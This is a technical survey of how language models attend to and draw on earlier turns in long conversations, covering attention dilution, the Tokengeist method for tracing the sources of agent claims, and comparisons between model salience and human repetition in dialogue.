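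Repeating the user's information helps less than the drift explanation would suggest. In the 2025 preprint, Laban and colleagues added a final turn that restated every piece:

| Model | Pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn | With a final restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The restatement put everything the model needed right before its answer, but it recovered only about half of the loss. Even this may overstate its effect, because the score counts a model's best attempt and the restatement gave the model an extra one. The rest of the loss must have a different cause, such as the model relying on its own earlier mistakes.

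*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't involve attention, which is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to treat a request given in pieces as they would treat the complete request, and the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance. Dilution therefore doesn't make the loss inevitable, though the training may have worked partly by changing where the models attend.

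Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, make the strongest claim for attention as the cause, attributing the decline to "attention pollution, dilution, and drift". Attention weights depend on how well each key matches the query, so they are wrong to write that standard attention gives every token in the context equal weight. Their system, Rhea, keeps lasting instructions at the start of the prompt, compresses the model's old replies and retrieves only the exchanges that seem relevant to the new request.

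In the researchers' tests on conversations of more than 60 turns, a GPT-4 judge gave Rhea 7.36 out of 10, compared with 6.32 for the same base model with the full history. For following earlier instructions, Rhea scored 8.18 and the base model 5.76. When the researchers kept the retrieval but removed the separate store of instructions, Rhea's score for following instructions fell to 1.95. They take this as support for their theory, but the retrieval step drops turns that look unrelated to the current question. An instruction to start every reply with "O" looks unrelated to a question about sport, so without the separate store the model probably never saw it.

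These scores rate the model's replies and don't show where its attention went. Rhea also changes several things at once, including the length of the prompt, the position of the instructions and the model's training. Discarding all old replies while keeping the rest of the system gave an instruction score of 7.89, so most of the benefit may come from removing text that misleads the model. A revised version of the paper, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, more cautiously presents the way prompts are put together as a contributing cause, and only as a "working hypothesis".

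In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to copy relevant earlier turns into its reasoning before answering, and measured how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the recalled text. They report that any single turn's share of attention "inevitably" falls as the dialogue grows, and that critical early information gets lost as a result. Dilution, the spreading of attention over more tokens, predicts a falling share even for a model that loses no information, so the claim that information gets lost needs separate evidence.

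Copying a turn gives the model a second, closer version of the same words, so better answers after copying don't show that low attention to the original caused the errors. Pang and colleagues also sorted their system's failures by type. In dialogues of 32 turns, the model didn't recall a needed turn in 35.9% of failures, up from 23.5% at eight turns. But in 38.8% of the failures at 32 turns, it recalled the right turns and still answered wrongly.

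To show that drift causes these errors, researchers would have to restore the lost attention and see whether the answers improve. Zhang and colleagues came closest to doing this, using 50 arithmetic problems that a model had got wrong because it misread a word. Increasing attention to the critical word fixed 45 of them. This is good evidence that too little attention can cause a mistake, but the researchers chose the problems and the words by hand, and the problems were short.

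Dangal and Shakya's test with four invented names gave the opposite result. OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials when the right name was 80 tokens back, up from 36% at 10 tokens, even though its average attention fell sharply over such distances. The layout also changed the spacing between competing facts, which may explain the improvement. Even so, a model can get better at using a fact at distances where its average attention is lower.

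### Controls for a long dialogue

Shuffling the turns separates content from position. It makes little sense for single turns, because "Since when?" needs something to refer to, so it's better to move self-contained exchanges as blocks. With five exchanges, five rotated versions of the conversation put each exchange in each position once. The researcher can then compute

corrected score = exchange's score − average score of all exchanges in that position

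If the exchange about A's diet scores 0.30 when it comes first, where the average is 0.28, its corrected score is 0.02. If it scores 0.12 when it comes last, where the average is 0.10, its corrected score is again 0.02, so most of the original 0.30 came from being first. The removal test needs to be repeated in each version, because the model itself may rely more on whatever comes first.

Adding irrelevant turns shows what length does. The filler should match the real turns in length and format, and it should go in two places. Before turn 1, it lengthens the conversation without moving turn 1 further from the reply. Between turn 1 and the reply, it does both. Comparing the scores with removal tests then helps to identify the cause:

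| Turn 1's share | Drop when turn 1 is removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Dilution |
| Falls | Falls | The model makes less use of turn 1 |
| Stays the same | Falls | The model still reads turn 1, but it affects the reply less |

Planting a fact in the conversation creates a test with a known answer. In the grill conversation, B could mention that the code for the garden gate is 4831, and A could ask for it 40 turns later. If changing the code to 7205 changes the reply accordingly, the model relies on that turn, and a method that doesn't rank that turn near the top isn't reliable at this length. Adding a second code, for a garage that nobody asks about, shows whether a method simply gives high scores to unusual numbers. Passing this test is only a minimum, because copying a code is much easier than working out why a guest plans to eat before a barbecue.

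## Tracing information that passes through intermediate turns

A planted fact appears in only one turn, but in real conversations people and models repeat things. Suppose B asks an AI assistant for help with a barbecue and mentions that A has stopped eating meat. The assistant later summarizes the guest list as "five meat eaters, one vegetarian", and then puts halloumi on the shopping list. An attention or salience measure for "halloumi" will probably rank that summary first and give B's remark a very low score. This ranking may be faithful, since the model could take everything it needs from the summary. A removal test would give the same result, because deleting B's remark leaves "one vegetarian" in place.

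But without the remark, the assistant would not have written "one vegetarian". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) separates the direct effect of a step on an AI agent's decision from its total effect, which includes the changes it causes in later steps. The direct effect can be close to zero while the total effect is large. Gradients and removal tests keep the words of later turns fixed, so they miss any effect that an earlier turn has by changing which words the assistant writes in those turns.

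One remedy is to score each link in the chain separately and combine the results, much as attention rollout does across layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "halloumi" gets 0.9 of its score from the guest list and 0.05 directly from B's remark, and that the guest list gets 0.8 of its own score from the remark:

total score of the remark = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77

Walker and Ewetz add up paths like this within a single response, after setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also sums direct and indirect paths for models that reason about images. Like rollout, summing paths this way treats influence as proportional to the scores, which can mislead. If the guest list got most of its score from turns about the five meat eaters, B's remark would get a low total, although "halloumi" depends only on "one vegetarian". Walker and Ewetz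 present their method as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's computation.

### How Tokengeist follows a claim

Tokengeist, which Tang and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in November, traces claims through whole conversations between users, assistants and tools (programs, such as a booking database, that an agent can call). It produces a map of links between turns instead of one total per source:

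1. Choose a span in an assistant turn, such as a single claim, and score all the earlier turns for it. Any scoring method will do, including averaged attention.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at any of these that came from the user or the system prompt, since the model didn't write them.
4. Link a tool's result to the assistant turn that called the tool. The model didn't write the result either, so there is no attention to read for it.
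5. For an assistant turn, take the high-scoring text as the new span and repeat the scoring, using only the turns before it. The trace can run up to eight links deep.
6. Finally, remove links whose scores are low relative to the strongest ones.

A single pass over the transcript traces the airline agent's promise of an insurance refund to the result of a cancellation call, which doesn't explain why the customer should get the money back. Tokengeist traces the promise to both the customer's health reason in turn 23 and the database record in turn 9. The first branch ends at turn 23 because the customer wrote it. The database record is a tool result, so Tokengeist links it to the call that fetched it and then looks for the source of the details in that call. Someone checking the promise can then compare the health reason and the record with the insurance terms.

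The pruning in step 6 matters more than the number of turns kept in step 2. On conversations Tang and colleagues set aside to choose their settings, following only the best turn at each step gave an F1 score of 0.729 for the links. Following three turns gave about 0.736 with pruning and 0.490 without it.

Tracing with plain attention is also fast, taking about 0.6 seconds per claim on the shorter conversations, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass.

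### How much repeating the scoring adds

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations, each with a reference map of where the information came from. The conversations come from ConFETTI, a set of human-simulated dialogues (109), and TauBench, in which GPT-4.1 agents handle airline and retail requests (576). The researchers measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

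Source recall is the share of a claim's original sources that a method finds. With plain averaged attention, a single pass found 11–38% of the sources and Tokengeist found 82–94%, depending on the model and dataset. Link F1 is stricter because it also penalises wrong links. The table gives both measures as percentages, averaged over the four models.

| Scoring method | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Link F1, ConFETTI | Link F1, TauBench |
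|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one pass | 33.7 | 15.4 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Attention, one pass plus tool links | 52.0 | 16.2 | 56.7 | 30.4 |
| Attention, full tracing | **91.9** | **86.9** | **70.3** | **52.5** |
| Text similarity, one pass | 58.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Text similarity, full tracing | 80.7 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 14.7 |
| ContextCite, one pass | 39.1 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 17.1 |
| ContextCite, full tracing | 83.9 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

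The second row adds the fixed links from tool results to tool calls, without repeating the scoring. On ConFETTI, these links account for more than half of the gain in link F1. On TauBench, where the chains are longer, they account for about a third of the F1 gain and almost none of the gain in source recall. Most of the improvement in finding distant sources therefore comes from repeating the scoring.

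The rise in link F1 is better evidence for Tokengeist than its source recall, which somewhat overstates how well it works because a method that returned every turn would score 100%. On TauBench, Tokengeist's maps include on average about 18 of a conversation's roughly 27 turns.

The text-similarity rows come from a method that uses a small separate network to compare the meaning of each earlier sentence with that of the target, without reading the language model's internals. In a single pass it finds more of the original sources than attention does, and with full tracing it finds about four fifths of them. High source recall therefore isn't evidence that a method has detected what a model relies on. Attention is better at finding the intermediate links, where text similarity does badly. ContextCite, which fits its scores to removal tests, comes close to attention on links, but each scoring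 step takes 64 runs of the model.

Sources linked to the target through long chains also tend to be far from it, so distance alone could explain why a single pass misses them. Tang and colleagues checked this by comparing sources at similar distances, and the number of links still mattered. Within four turns of the target, one pass of attention found 65.0% of ConFETTI's sources that were one link away, but only 29.9% of those two or three links away.

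I disagree with Tang and colleagues that distance matters far less than the number of links. For sources one link away, the share found fell from 65.0% within four turns to 31.8% at ten turns or more. On TauBench it fell from 59.1% to 18.6%. Distance reduced the share about as much as one or two extra links did. Their comparison relies on sources at least four links away but within four turns, and there are too few of those to support it.

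### What the reference maps record

Language models produced the reference maps. GPT-5.4 chose the target spans, and then it and three newer GPT models each mapped the spans' sources independently. For most targets, Tang and colleagues picked a map with a set of turns that at least two models agreed on. For the 52 hardest cases, a person chose among the candidate maps.

The maps seem to describe the text reasonably well. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's early maps and accepted 95 as correct or nearly so, though all three initially agreed on only 64. Automatic checks found formal defects, such as quotations that did not appear in the cited turn, in 18.9% of the early maps and none of the final ones. The annotating models also agreed closely with each other, but they come from a single developer and could make the same mistakes.

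A more basic limit is that the maps show where information came from, not what the model computed. Annotators were instructed to include a turn only if the later text would be wrong or incomplete without it. They judged this by reading, without removing the turn and running the agent again. In the airline example, a careless agent might promise a refund to anyone who asks, and the reference would still include the health reason and the record. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, so a good score is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

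The annotators also followed some of the same rules as Tokengeist. Under their instructions, a tool result depends only on the call that produced it, and Tokengeist adds that link automatically. Part of the gain in link F1 therefore comes from this shared rule.

When an agent makes a mistake, such a map can leave out the information it should have used. In one conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels both. The reference traces its report of the cancelled flight to the first request, which contained the wrong instruction. The correction gets no link, although the agent's error was failing to follow it. With plain attention, Tokengeist raised the F1 score for finding the source of the error from 0.155 to 0.657 across the benchmark's incorrect claims. The score for finding the evidence the agent should have used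 stayed at about 0.3.

To test reliance along a whole chain, a researcher can change the source and have the agent regenerate its later turns. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* lists several ways to intervene, including forcing a tool to return a different result. For the airline agent, a researcher could change the record in turn 9 so that the customer has no insurance, then see how often the agent still promises a refund. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* mainly resamples a step, letting the same agent choose that step again, and avoids deleting steps because deletion creates situations the agent wouldn't normally meet.

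It's also unclear how well Tokengeist would work in ordinary conversation. Nearly all the long chains in the benchmark run through tool calls, and Tang and colleagues leave dialogue without tools to future work. The trace stops at user turns, which could be a particular problem in conversation. If a user writes "I'll take the second one", the information is in the assistant's earlier list, but the trace doesn't reach it.

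### Reading one model's transcript with another

In the main tests, the four open models read conversations they had not written. Llama's attention to GPT-4.1's refund promise therefore shows how Llama processes the promise, not how GPT-4.1 came to make it. Llama serves as a surrogate because researchers can inspect its internals but not GPT-4.1's.

To check whether this changed their results, Tang and colleagues had Llama and Qwen rewrite the assistant turns. They kept only targets for which the model had written every assistant turn in the chain. On these targets, tracing raised Llama's link F1 from 52.5% in one pass to 83.0% on ConFETTI, and from 32.1% to 58.7% on TauBench. Qwen's results were similar. Tracing therefore also helps when a model reads text it wrote, but the remaining targets had shorter chains, and the models reproduced only about half of the original tool calls.

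For 36 turns that Llama had written, the researchers also compared its attention while writing with its attention when reading the finished transcript. The two were practically identical when the transcript included the original system prompt. Without it, the three highest-scoring turns were the same in only one of the 36 cases. A transcript is therefore a poor basis for reconstructing a model's attention without the system prompt, which companies often keep private.

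Different models may give similar readings because averaged attention depends heavily on the text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 models on 850 documents. They averaged the attention each token received over all heads and later positions, taking into account the size of the vectors the token passed on. A model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, and 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. This helps explain why Tokengeist works with several readers. It also means that agreement between two models' attention is weak evidence that they use the text in the same way.

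In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared attention and removal effects across models, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured a sentence's removal effect by deleting it and recording the change in the model's preference between the two answers. Averaged attention was similar across open models, with a median *r*² of 0.90, which means that one model's scores explained 90% of the variation in another's. But attention in one model explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's removal effects, partly because attention has no sign and so can't show which answer a sentence favors. It predicted the size of the effects somewhat better, explaining 12–14% of the variation for sentences in the passage. Removal effects in open models were better predictors of those in closed models, with a median *r*² of 0.40.

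A surrogate from the same family can do much better. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) gave smaller Llama models the answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had written, and removed sentences from the source documents. The small models' removal scores correlated with the large model's at 0.88 to 0.94. The documents were encyclopaedia articles, and the study did not test whether the scores also correlate between families.

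Models from different families agree more often on which sentence is most influential when the answer depends strongly on one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence in 63% of the top third, so part of the agreement comes from word matching. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when the two models would agree.

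Surrogates are much less useful for explaining mistakes they don't share. Chlenski and colleagues looked at wrong answers from six models on questions where Qwen depended strongly on one sentence. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer, its most influential sentence matched the other model's in 66–80% of cases. When Qwen answered correctly, the sentences matched in only 40–49% of cases. It therefore makes sense to check whether Llama would make the same refund promise as GPT-4.1 before using Llama to investigate it.

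## Comparing model salience with repetition between human speakers

Researchers can compute the same scores for two models and compare them directly, but people have no attention weights or gradients. Repetition in a transcript offers indirect evidence of what influenced a speaker. If B mentions "the diamond mine" and A says "the diamond mine" two turns later, B's turn probably influenced A's choice of words. Molnar and colleagues built on this idea in 2023 by asking whether the factors that predict repetition between people also predict which turns receive high salience in a language model.

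### Why speakers repeat each other

People often reuse each other's phrases in conversation. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) searched 187 recorded British conversations for sequences of at least three words that occurred at least three times in the same conversation. They found 60,494 occurrences, an average of more than 300 per conversation. Most were all-purpose phrases such as "a lot of" and "I don't know". Fewer than one in ten contained a noun tied to the topic, as in "playing table tennis".

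Psychologists have proposed several causes of repetition between speakers. One is priming, in which hearing a word or a structure makes a speaker more likely to use it soon afterwards, usually without noticing. After "I gave you the book", a speaker may be more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Patients who have trouble consciously remembering a sentence still tend to reuse its structure, so structural priming doesn't seem to require looking back at the earlier turn.

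Pickering and Garrod propose a broader idea, alignment, in which two speakers gradually come to share words, structures and a picture of the situation. They treat repetition as a visible sign of this process. Brennan and Clark emphasise agreed ways of referring to things, which they call conceptual pacts. Once two people have settled on "the rope bridge" for a landmark, they tend to keep using that name. Priming should fade within a few turns, whereas a pact could last the whole conversation, so the rate at which repetition declines is some evidence about its cause.

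Repetition also makes speech easier to predict. Giulianelli and colleagues estimated this with a version of GPT-2 that they trained on conversations and updated after every turn. The repeated phrases averaged 2 bits less information per word than other word sequences, making each word about four times as probable.

### Ten turns at a time

Molnar and colleagues used two collections of spoken English. Switchboard has 1,155 phone conversations between people of equal status on everyday topics. Map Task has 128 conversations in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a map. The researchers cut these into overlapping windows of ten turns, 8,705 from Switchboard and 2,395 from Map Task. The tenth turn was the target, and the nine before it were the context. They compared the target with each earlier turn using two measures:

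vocabulary overlap = words in the target that also occur in the earlier turn / words in the target

phrase overlap = phrases that occur in both turns / words in the target

A phrase is a sequence of at least two words that both speakers use. Here are the human averages:

| Measure | Partner's turns | Speaker's own turns |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase overlap, Switchboard | **0.006** | 0.001 |
| Phrase overlap, Map Task | **0.028** | 0.011 |
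| Vocabulary overlap, Switchboard | 0.116 | **0.161** |
| Vocabulary overlap, Map Task | 0.118 | **0.164** |

People repeated their partner's phrases more than their own, but the reverse was true for single words. This is partly because a phrase is counted only if both speakers use it, so repeating a favourite expression doesn't count as self-repetition unless the partner says it too.

Repetition of the partner's phrases also declined with distance. Phrase overlap fell by about 0.005 with each additional turn of distance on Map Task, and by about 0.001 on Switchboard. Repetition of a speaker's own phrases hardly declined. Molnar and colleagues write that vocabulary overlap does not decline with distance, but their regressions gave mixed results. Overlap with the speaker's own words fell with distance on Switchboard, and overlap with the partner's words fell on Map Task.

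An earlier study of whole Switchboard conversations found no decline in phrase repetition. The researchers suggest that speakers may repeat a phrase in several short bursts, which would look local in a ten-turn window but not over a whole call.

### What the models repeated

Molnar and colleagues tested GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT before and after fine-tuning them on the conversations. DialoGPT had been trained on written online dialogue. Each model has about 120 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers had each model write five versions of the tenth turn for each window.

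After tuning, all three models showed the same contrast as people, repeating more of the partner's phrases and more of the speaker's own words. The amount of repetition was also close to that of people. On Switchboard, phrase overlap with the partner's turns was 0.006 for people and 0.005 to 0.007 for the tuned models. Tuning helped DialoGPT most, raising its overlap from 0.002 to 0.006.

The models matched people less well on the effect of distance. On Map Task, their repetition of the partner's phrases fell by only 0.002 to 0.003 for each turn of distance, about half the human rate. The models also differed from people in what predicted repetition. On Switchboard, for example, tuned GPT-2 tended to reuse phrases that were less specific to the conversation, which human speakers did not.

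### Where the salience fell

To study what they call comprehension, the researchers gave the same models the tenth turn as the person actually said it. They used DeepLIFT to score each earlier token's salience to that turn, and combined the scores into one scaled and centred number per turn. They then fitted mixed-effects regressions, which let each conversation and window have its own average level, on distance, speaker, the two kinds of overlap, how specific the shared phrases were to the window, and how often those phrases occurred.

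The table shows the change in salience for each additional turn of distance. A negative number means older turns had lower salience, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Switchboard, before tuning | Switchboard, after | Map Task, before | Map Task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.002 | **−0.009** | n.s. | n.s. |
| OPT | −0.014 | −0.004 | −0.008 | n.s. |
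| DialoGPT | 0.012 | n.s. | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Molnar and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models to assign salience more locally in open conversation. This fits GPT-2, whose salience after tuning declined by 0.009 per turn, or 0.07 from the nearest turn to the furthest, but not OPT, whose decline became much weaker. DialoGPT stopped favouring older turns but didn't start favouring recent ones. On Map Task, no tuned model gave recent turns more salience, and DialoGPT still favoured older ones.

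The scale of these slopes is also unclear. Centred scores average zero within a window, but the regressions have intercepts near 0.5 for both turns and speaker labels, so the researchers seem to have rescaled the scores in a way they don't describe.

Tuned GPT-2 also gave the speaker's own earlier turns on Switchboard 0.033 less salience than the partner's. This could reflect greater reliance on what the other person said, or it could be an effect of recency, since speakers alternate and the most recent turn always belongs to the partner. If that turn gets extra salience, a regression with a linear distance term will attribute part of it to the partner. Adding a separate term for the last turn would show whether any difference between speakers remains.

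### Repeated phrases and repeated words

For tuned GPT-2 on Switchboard, phrase overlap predicted higher salience (coefficient 0.277), while vocabulary overlap predicted lower salience (−0.308). The study's poster, *Attribution & Alignment*, states that "models assign more salience to utterances containing repetitions in the context".

Nobody can repeat a phrase without repeating its words, however, so the two coefficients have to be added together. Suppose the target has ten words and repeats "the diamond mine" from an earlier turn. That is one phrase and three words:

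effect of the phrase = 0.277 × 1/10 ≈ +0.03

effect of the words = −0.308 × 3/10 ≈ −0.09

The predicted salience of the earlier turn therefore falls by about 0.06. If the phrase counted once for each of its three words, the two effects would almost cancel, leaving a change of −0.01. Neither calculation supports the sentence on the poster. The coefficients support a narrower claim, that among turns that share the same number of words with the target, those that share them as phrases score higher.

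Large coefficients with opposite signs are also common when predictors are strongly correlated, as these two must be. Fitting each measure without the other would be a simple check. Very short replies may contribute too. If A says only "yeah" and an earlier turn contains "yeah", the vocabulary overlap is 1, although the earlier turn may have had little influence on the reply.

GPT-2 showed this pattern before it was tuned on dialogue (0.323 and −0.383), so the tuning didn't create it. The pattern also appears in a weaker form on Map Task, although the paper's text reports the phrase effect only for Switchboard. For tuned OPT and DialoGPT on Switchboard, phrase overlap had no significant effect and vocabulary overlap had a small negative one.

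Speaker labels gave a more consistent result. Before tuning, labels nearer the target usually scored higher than distant ones, but after tuning the scores were nearly the same at every distance. Molnar and colleagues speculate that the models had learned to use labels as regular markers of a change of speaker. Swapping or deleting individual labels would test this, since similar scores could also mean that no single label matters much.

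### Speaking is different from understanding

Even without these complications, it would be hard to infer from this study that models process dialogue as people do. The human data show what people said, while the salience scores concern how a model predicts someone else's turn. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet tell precisely where people place salience when comprehending. They assume that the same influences, such as priming, act on both speaking and understanding.

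Counting repeated words can also miss the turn that matters. In the grill conversation, the only word that "I'll eat before I come" repeats from B is "come", from the invitation in turn 4. Turn 1 gives A's reason, but it contains "eating" rather than "eat", so the only identical word it shares with that sentence is "I".

In the study, salience and repetition followed different patterns within a single model. After tuning on Switchboard, GPT-2's salience began to decline with distance, while the decline in its phrase repetition became weaker. On Map Task, both people and GPT-2 repeated nearby phrases more, yet GPT-2's salience was flat. If salience tracked the process behind repetition, it should have declined most clearly on Map Task, where human repetition falls fastest.

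A preference for recent turns could also have causes unrelated to human-like comprehension. DeepLIFT itself might favour some positions. Untuned OPT and untuned DialoGPT had slopes in opposite directions, so it doesn't favour recent turns in every model, but it could still distort the scores of a particular model. A removal test on the same windows would settle this, but the researchers didn't run one. They also left turn length out of the regressions, although salience summed over tokens can grow with length.

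Training text is the other likely cause. A model trained to predict phone calls will learn to use recent turns because they improve its predictions, regardless of how human listeners process them. One control would be to fine-tune a second copy of GPT-2 on the same conversations with whole exchanges in shuffled order. If salience in this copy still declined with distance, the order of topics in the calls could not explain the decline.

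Similar amounts of repetition don't imply similar mechanisms either. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and finds that distinct mechanisms in a model can produce the same behaviour. Attention to repeated words can also rise while their influence falls. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a word's probability rose as the prompt repeated it, but had fallen below its peak by the thirtieth repetition, even in sentences that called for the repeated word. Total attention to the repetitions kept growing in every model whose attention was examined except ModernBERT-large.

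### Repetition in larger models

Later studies cover much larger models, but they measure what the models write or predict and don't score the salience of earlier turns. The broadest, *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026), examined sixteen Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models replaced one speaker in 707 English conversations, so Eberstadt could compare each reply with what a person had said at the same point.

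All sixteen models' replies were closer to the previous turn than people's were, in both wording and meaning. Every instruction-tuned model also reused more of the previous turn's grammatical patterns than people did. But these models' replies contain more grammatical structure, which creates more chances for a match. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds of reusing a given pattern were about 40% lower after instruction tuning than before. Much of the extra overlap in assistants' replies, compared with those of pretrained models, therefore comes from how much assistants write rather than from a greater tendency to copy users. The conversations came from websites for learners of English, and replies were limited to 40 tokens, so results may differ for longer chats.

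*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) examines how far back in the dialogue the repeated material appears. For many features, models followed the human trend across earlier turns, but their overlap in proper nouns jumped well above the human level on the turn just before the reply. A straight line fitted to distance would miss this kind of last-turn boost.

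Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) built a large set of sentences to test language models for structural priming, in which one sentence makes another with the same structure more probable. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair found that many factors that predict priming in people also predict it in models. But shared function words, such as "the" and "to", predicted it surprisingly well in models, which studies of people have not shown for the sentences tested.

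Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, extended this to generation. They gave seven pretrained models with up to 9 billion parameters a sentence such as "A professor gave a paper to a student", followed by the start of another sentence to complete. The models used a structure more often after a sentence with that structure than after a sentence with a different structure or no sentence. Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more words, but Pucci and colleagues can't tell which kind of repetition causes the other. They propose future work using attribution to find the tokens that drive the repetitions.

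Shared conventions for referring to things are harder to reproduce than either kind of repetition because they depend on the partner. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people and language models can both develop such conventions, but not with each other. A model might therefore repeat phrases as often as people do without having agreed with its partner on how to use them.

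### Comparing listeners with models

A fair comparison would give people and models the same task on the same text. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, did this with stories instead of dialogue. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, repeating each passage up to three times and asking participants at intervals to predict the next word. They then compared the share of correct predictions at each point with GPT-2's accuracy.

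The correlation between GPT-2 and people was 0.87 on the first presentation of one passage, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 became almost perfect after seeing the passage once. A model can thus closely resemble people on new text and still handle repetition very differently. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) identifies this near-perfect memory for earlier words as a general obstacle to using models as stand-ins for readers.

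Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it, which lets the model copy the continuation. The researchers added a bias to the attention scores in one layer, so that a token *k* positions back received

new score = (query · key) / √*d* + *α* × *k*^(−exp(*β*))

with *α* and *β* learned separately for each head. The formula follows the way human memory fades, quickly at first and then more slowly. With the bias, GPT-2's predictions on repeated passages came closer to people's, including on passages the researchers had not used to fit it. Its match with people on first presentations became slightly worse.

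The same approach could work for conversations if researchers also changed the earlier turns. Separate groups of people would read different versions of a dialogue and predict a word in the final turn. For each earlier turn, the researchers could compute

human drop = share who predict the word with the turn − share who predict it without the turn

Researchers would make the same changes for the model, measure the drop in the word's probability, and check whether the model's salience scores rank the turns in the same order as the drops measured in humans.

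To separate the effects of repetition and distance, some versions of the dialogue would use the target phrase in the earlier turn and others would use a paraphrase, at both short and long distances. If the target is "bridge", the earlier turn might mention "the rope bridge" or "the crossing made of rope". Irrelevant exchanges after that turn could increase the distance without changing the turn.

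The experiment would need a fair number of people. If 60 of 100 readers predict "bridge" when they see the turn and 40 of another 100 predict it when they don't, the human drop is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.07. Detecting smaller effects would require larger groups or many dialogues. Typing a prediction is also a small act of production, and someone reading a transcript has made no agreements with either speaker. Testing the original speakers would address the second problem, but they would already know what came next unless the researchers interrupted them as they talked.

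## Comparing model readings with the context that people mark or need

Besides counting repeated phrases, researchers can ask people to mark the earlier text that an utterance responds to, or the words that settle an ambiguity. This shows what people consider relevant. To find out what people need, researchers can hide part of the text and check whether they still understand the rest. In the grill conversation, most annotators would probably say that "I'll eat before I come" responds to "Mostly steak" in turn 6. But a reader who has seen only turns 6 and 7 can't know that A has given up meat.

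### Turning attention into reply links

Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, tested whether attention weights can be used to recover which utterance responds to which. They used STAC, a corpus of online game players' chats in which experts had linked utterances to the earlier ones they respond to, such as an answer to its question. An utterance here is usually a single clause, so one turn can contain several. The average dialogue has 11 utterances and three speakers.

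The model was BART, whose first half, the encoder, reads a whole text in both directions. Li and colleagues turned its attention into links in four steps:

1. Take the table of attention weights from one encoder head.
2. Average the weights between the tokens of each pair of utterances, which gives one number per pair.
3. Discard every link to a later utterance, since nobody can respond to something that hasn't been said yet.
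4. Find the tree with the highest total weight that connects all the utterances without any links crossing.

Because every link goes back in time, the last step mostly amounts to linking each utterance to the earlier one with the highest weight. Suppose one player asks "Anyone got wheat?", a second says "Hang on" and a third says "I do". If "I do" has an average weight of 0.08 with the question and 0.05 with "Hang on", the method correctly links it to the question, even though "Hang on" is nearer.

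The encoder has 12 layers with 16 heads each, so every dialogue yields 192 candidate trees. To choose among them without labels, Li and colleagues computed how strongly each head supports its own tree:

support = sum of the weights on the tree's links / number of links

They picked the head with the highest support, either once for the whole corpus or separately for each dialogue. In a second version, they used up to 50 labelled dialogues to find the head whose trees best matched the experts' links. They also trained BART to put shuffled dialogues back in order, which teaches it conversational structure without using any of the links. The table gives the F1 scores for the links.

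| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Link each utterance to the previous one | 56.8 |
| BART, one head chosen by support | 56.6 |
| BART trained on reordering, head chosen by support for each dialogue | 57.2 |
| BART trained on reordering, head chosen with 50 labelled dialogues | 59.3 |
| BART trained on reordering, best head in hindsight | 59.5 |
| Parser trained on the experts' links | 73.8 |

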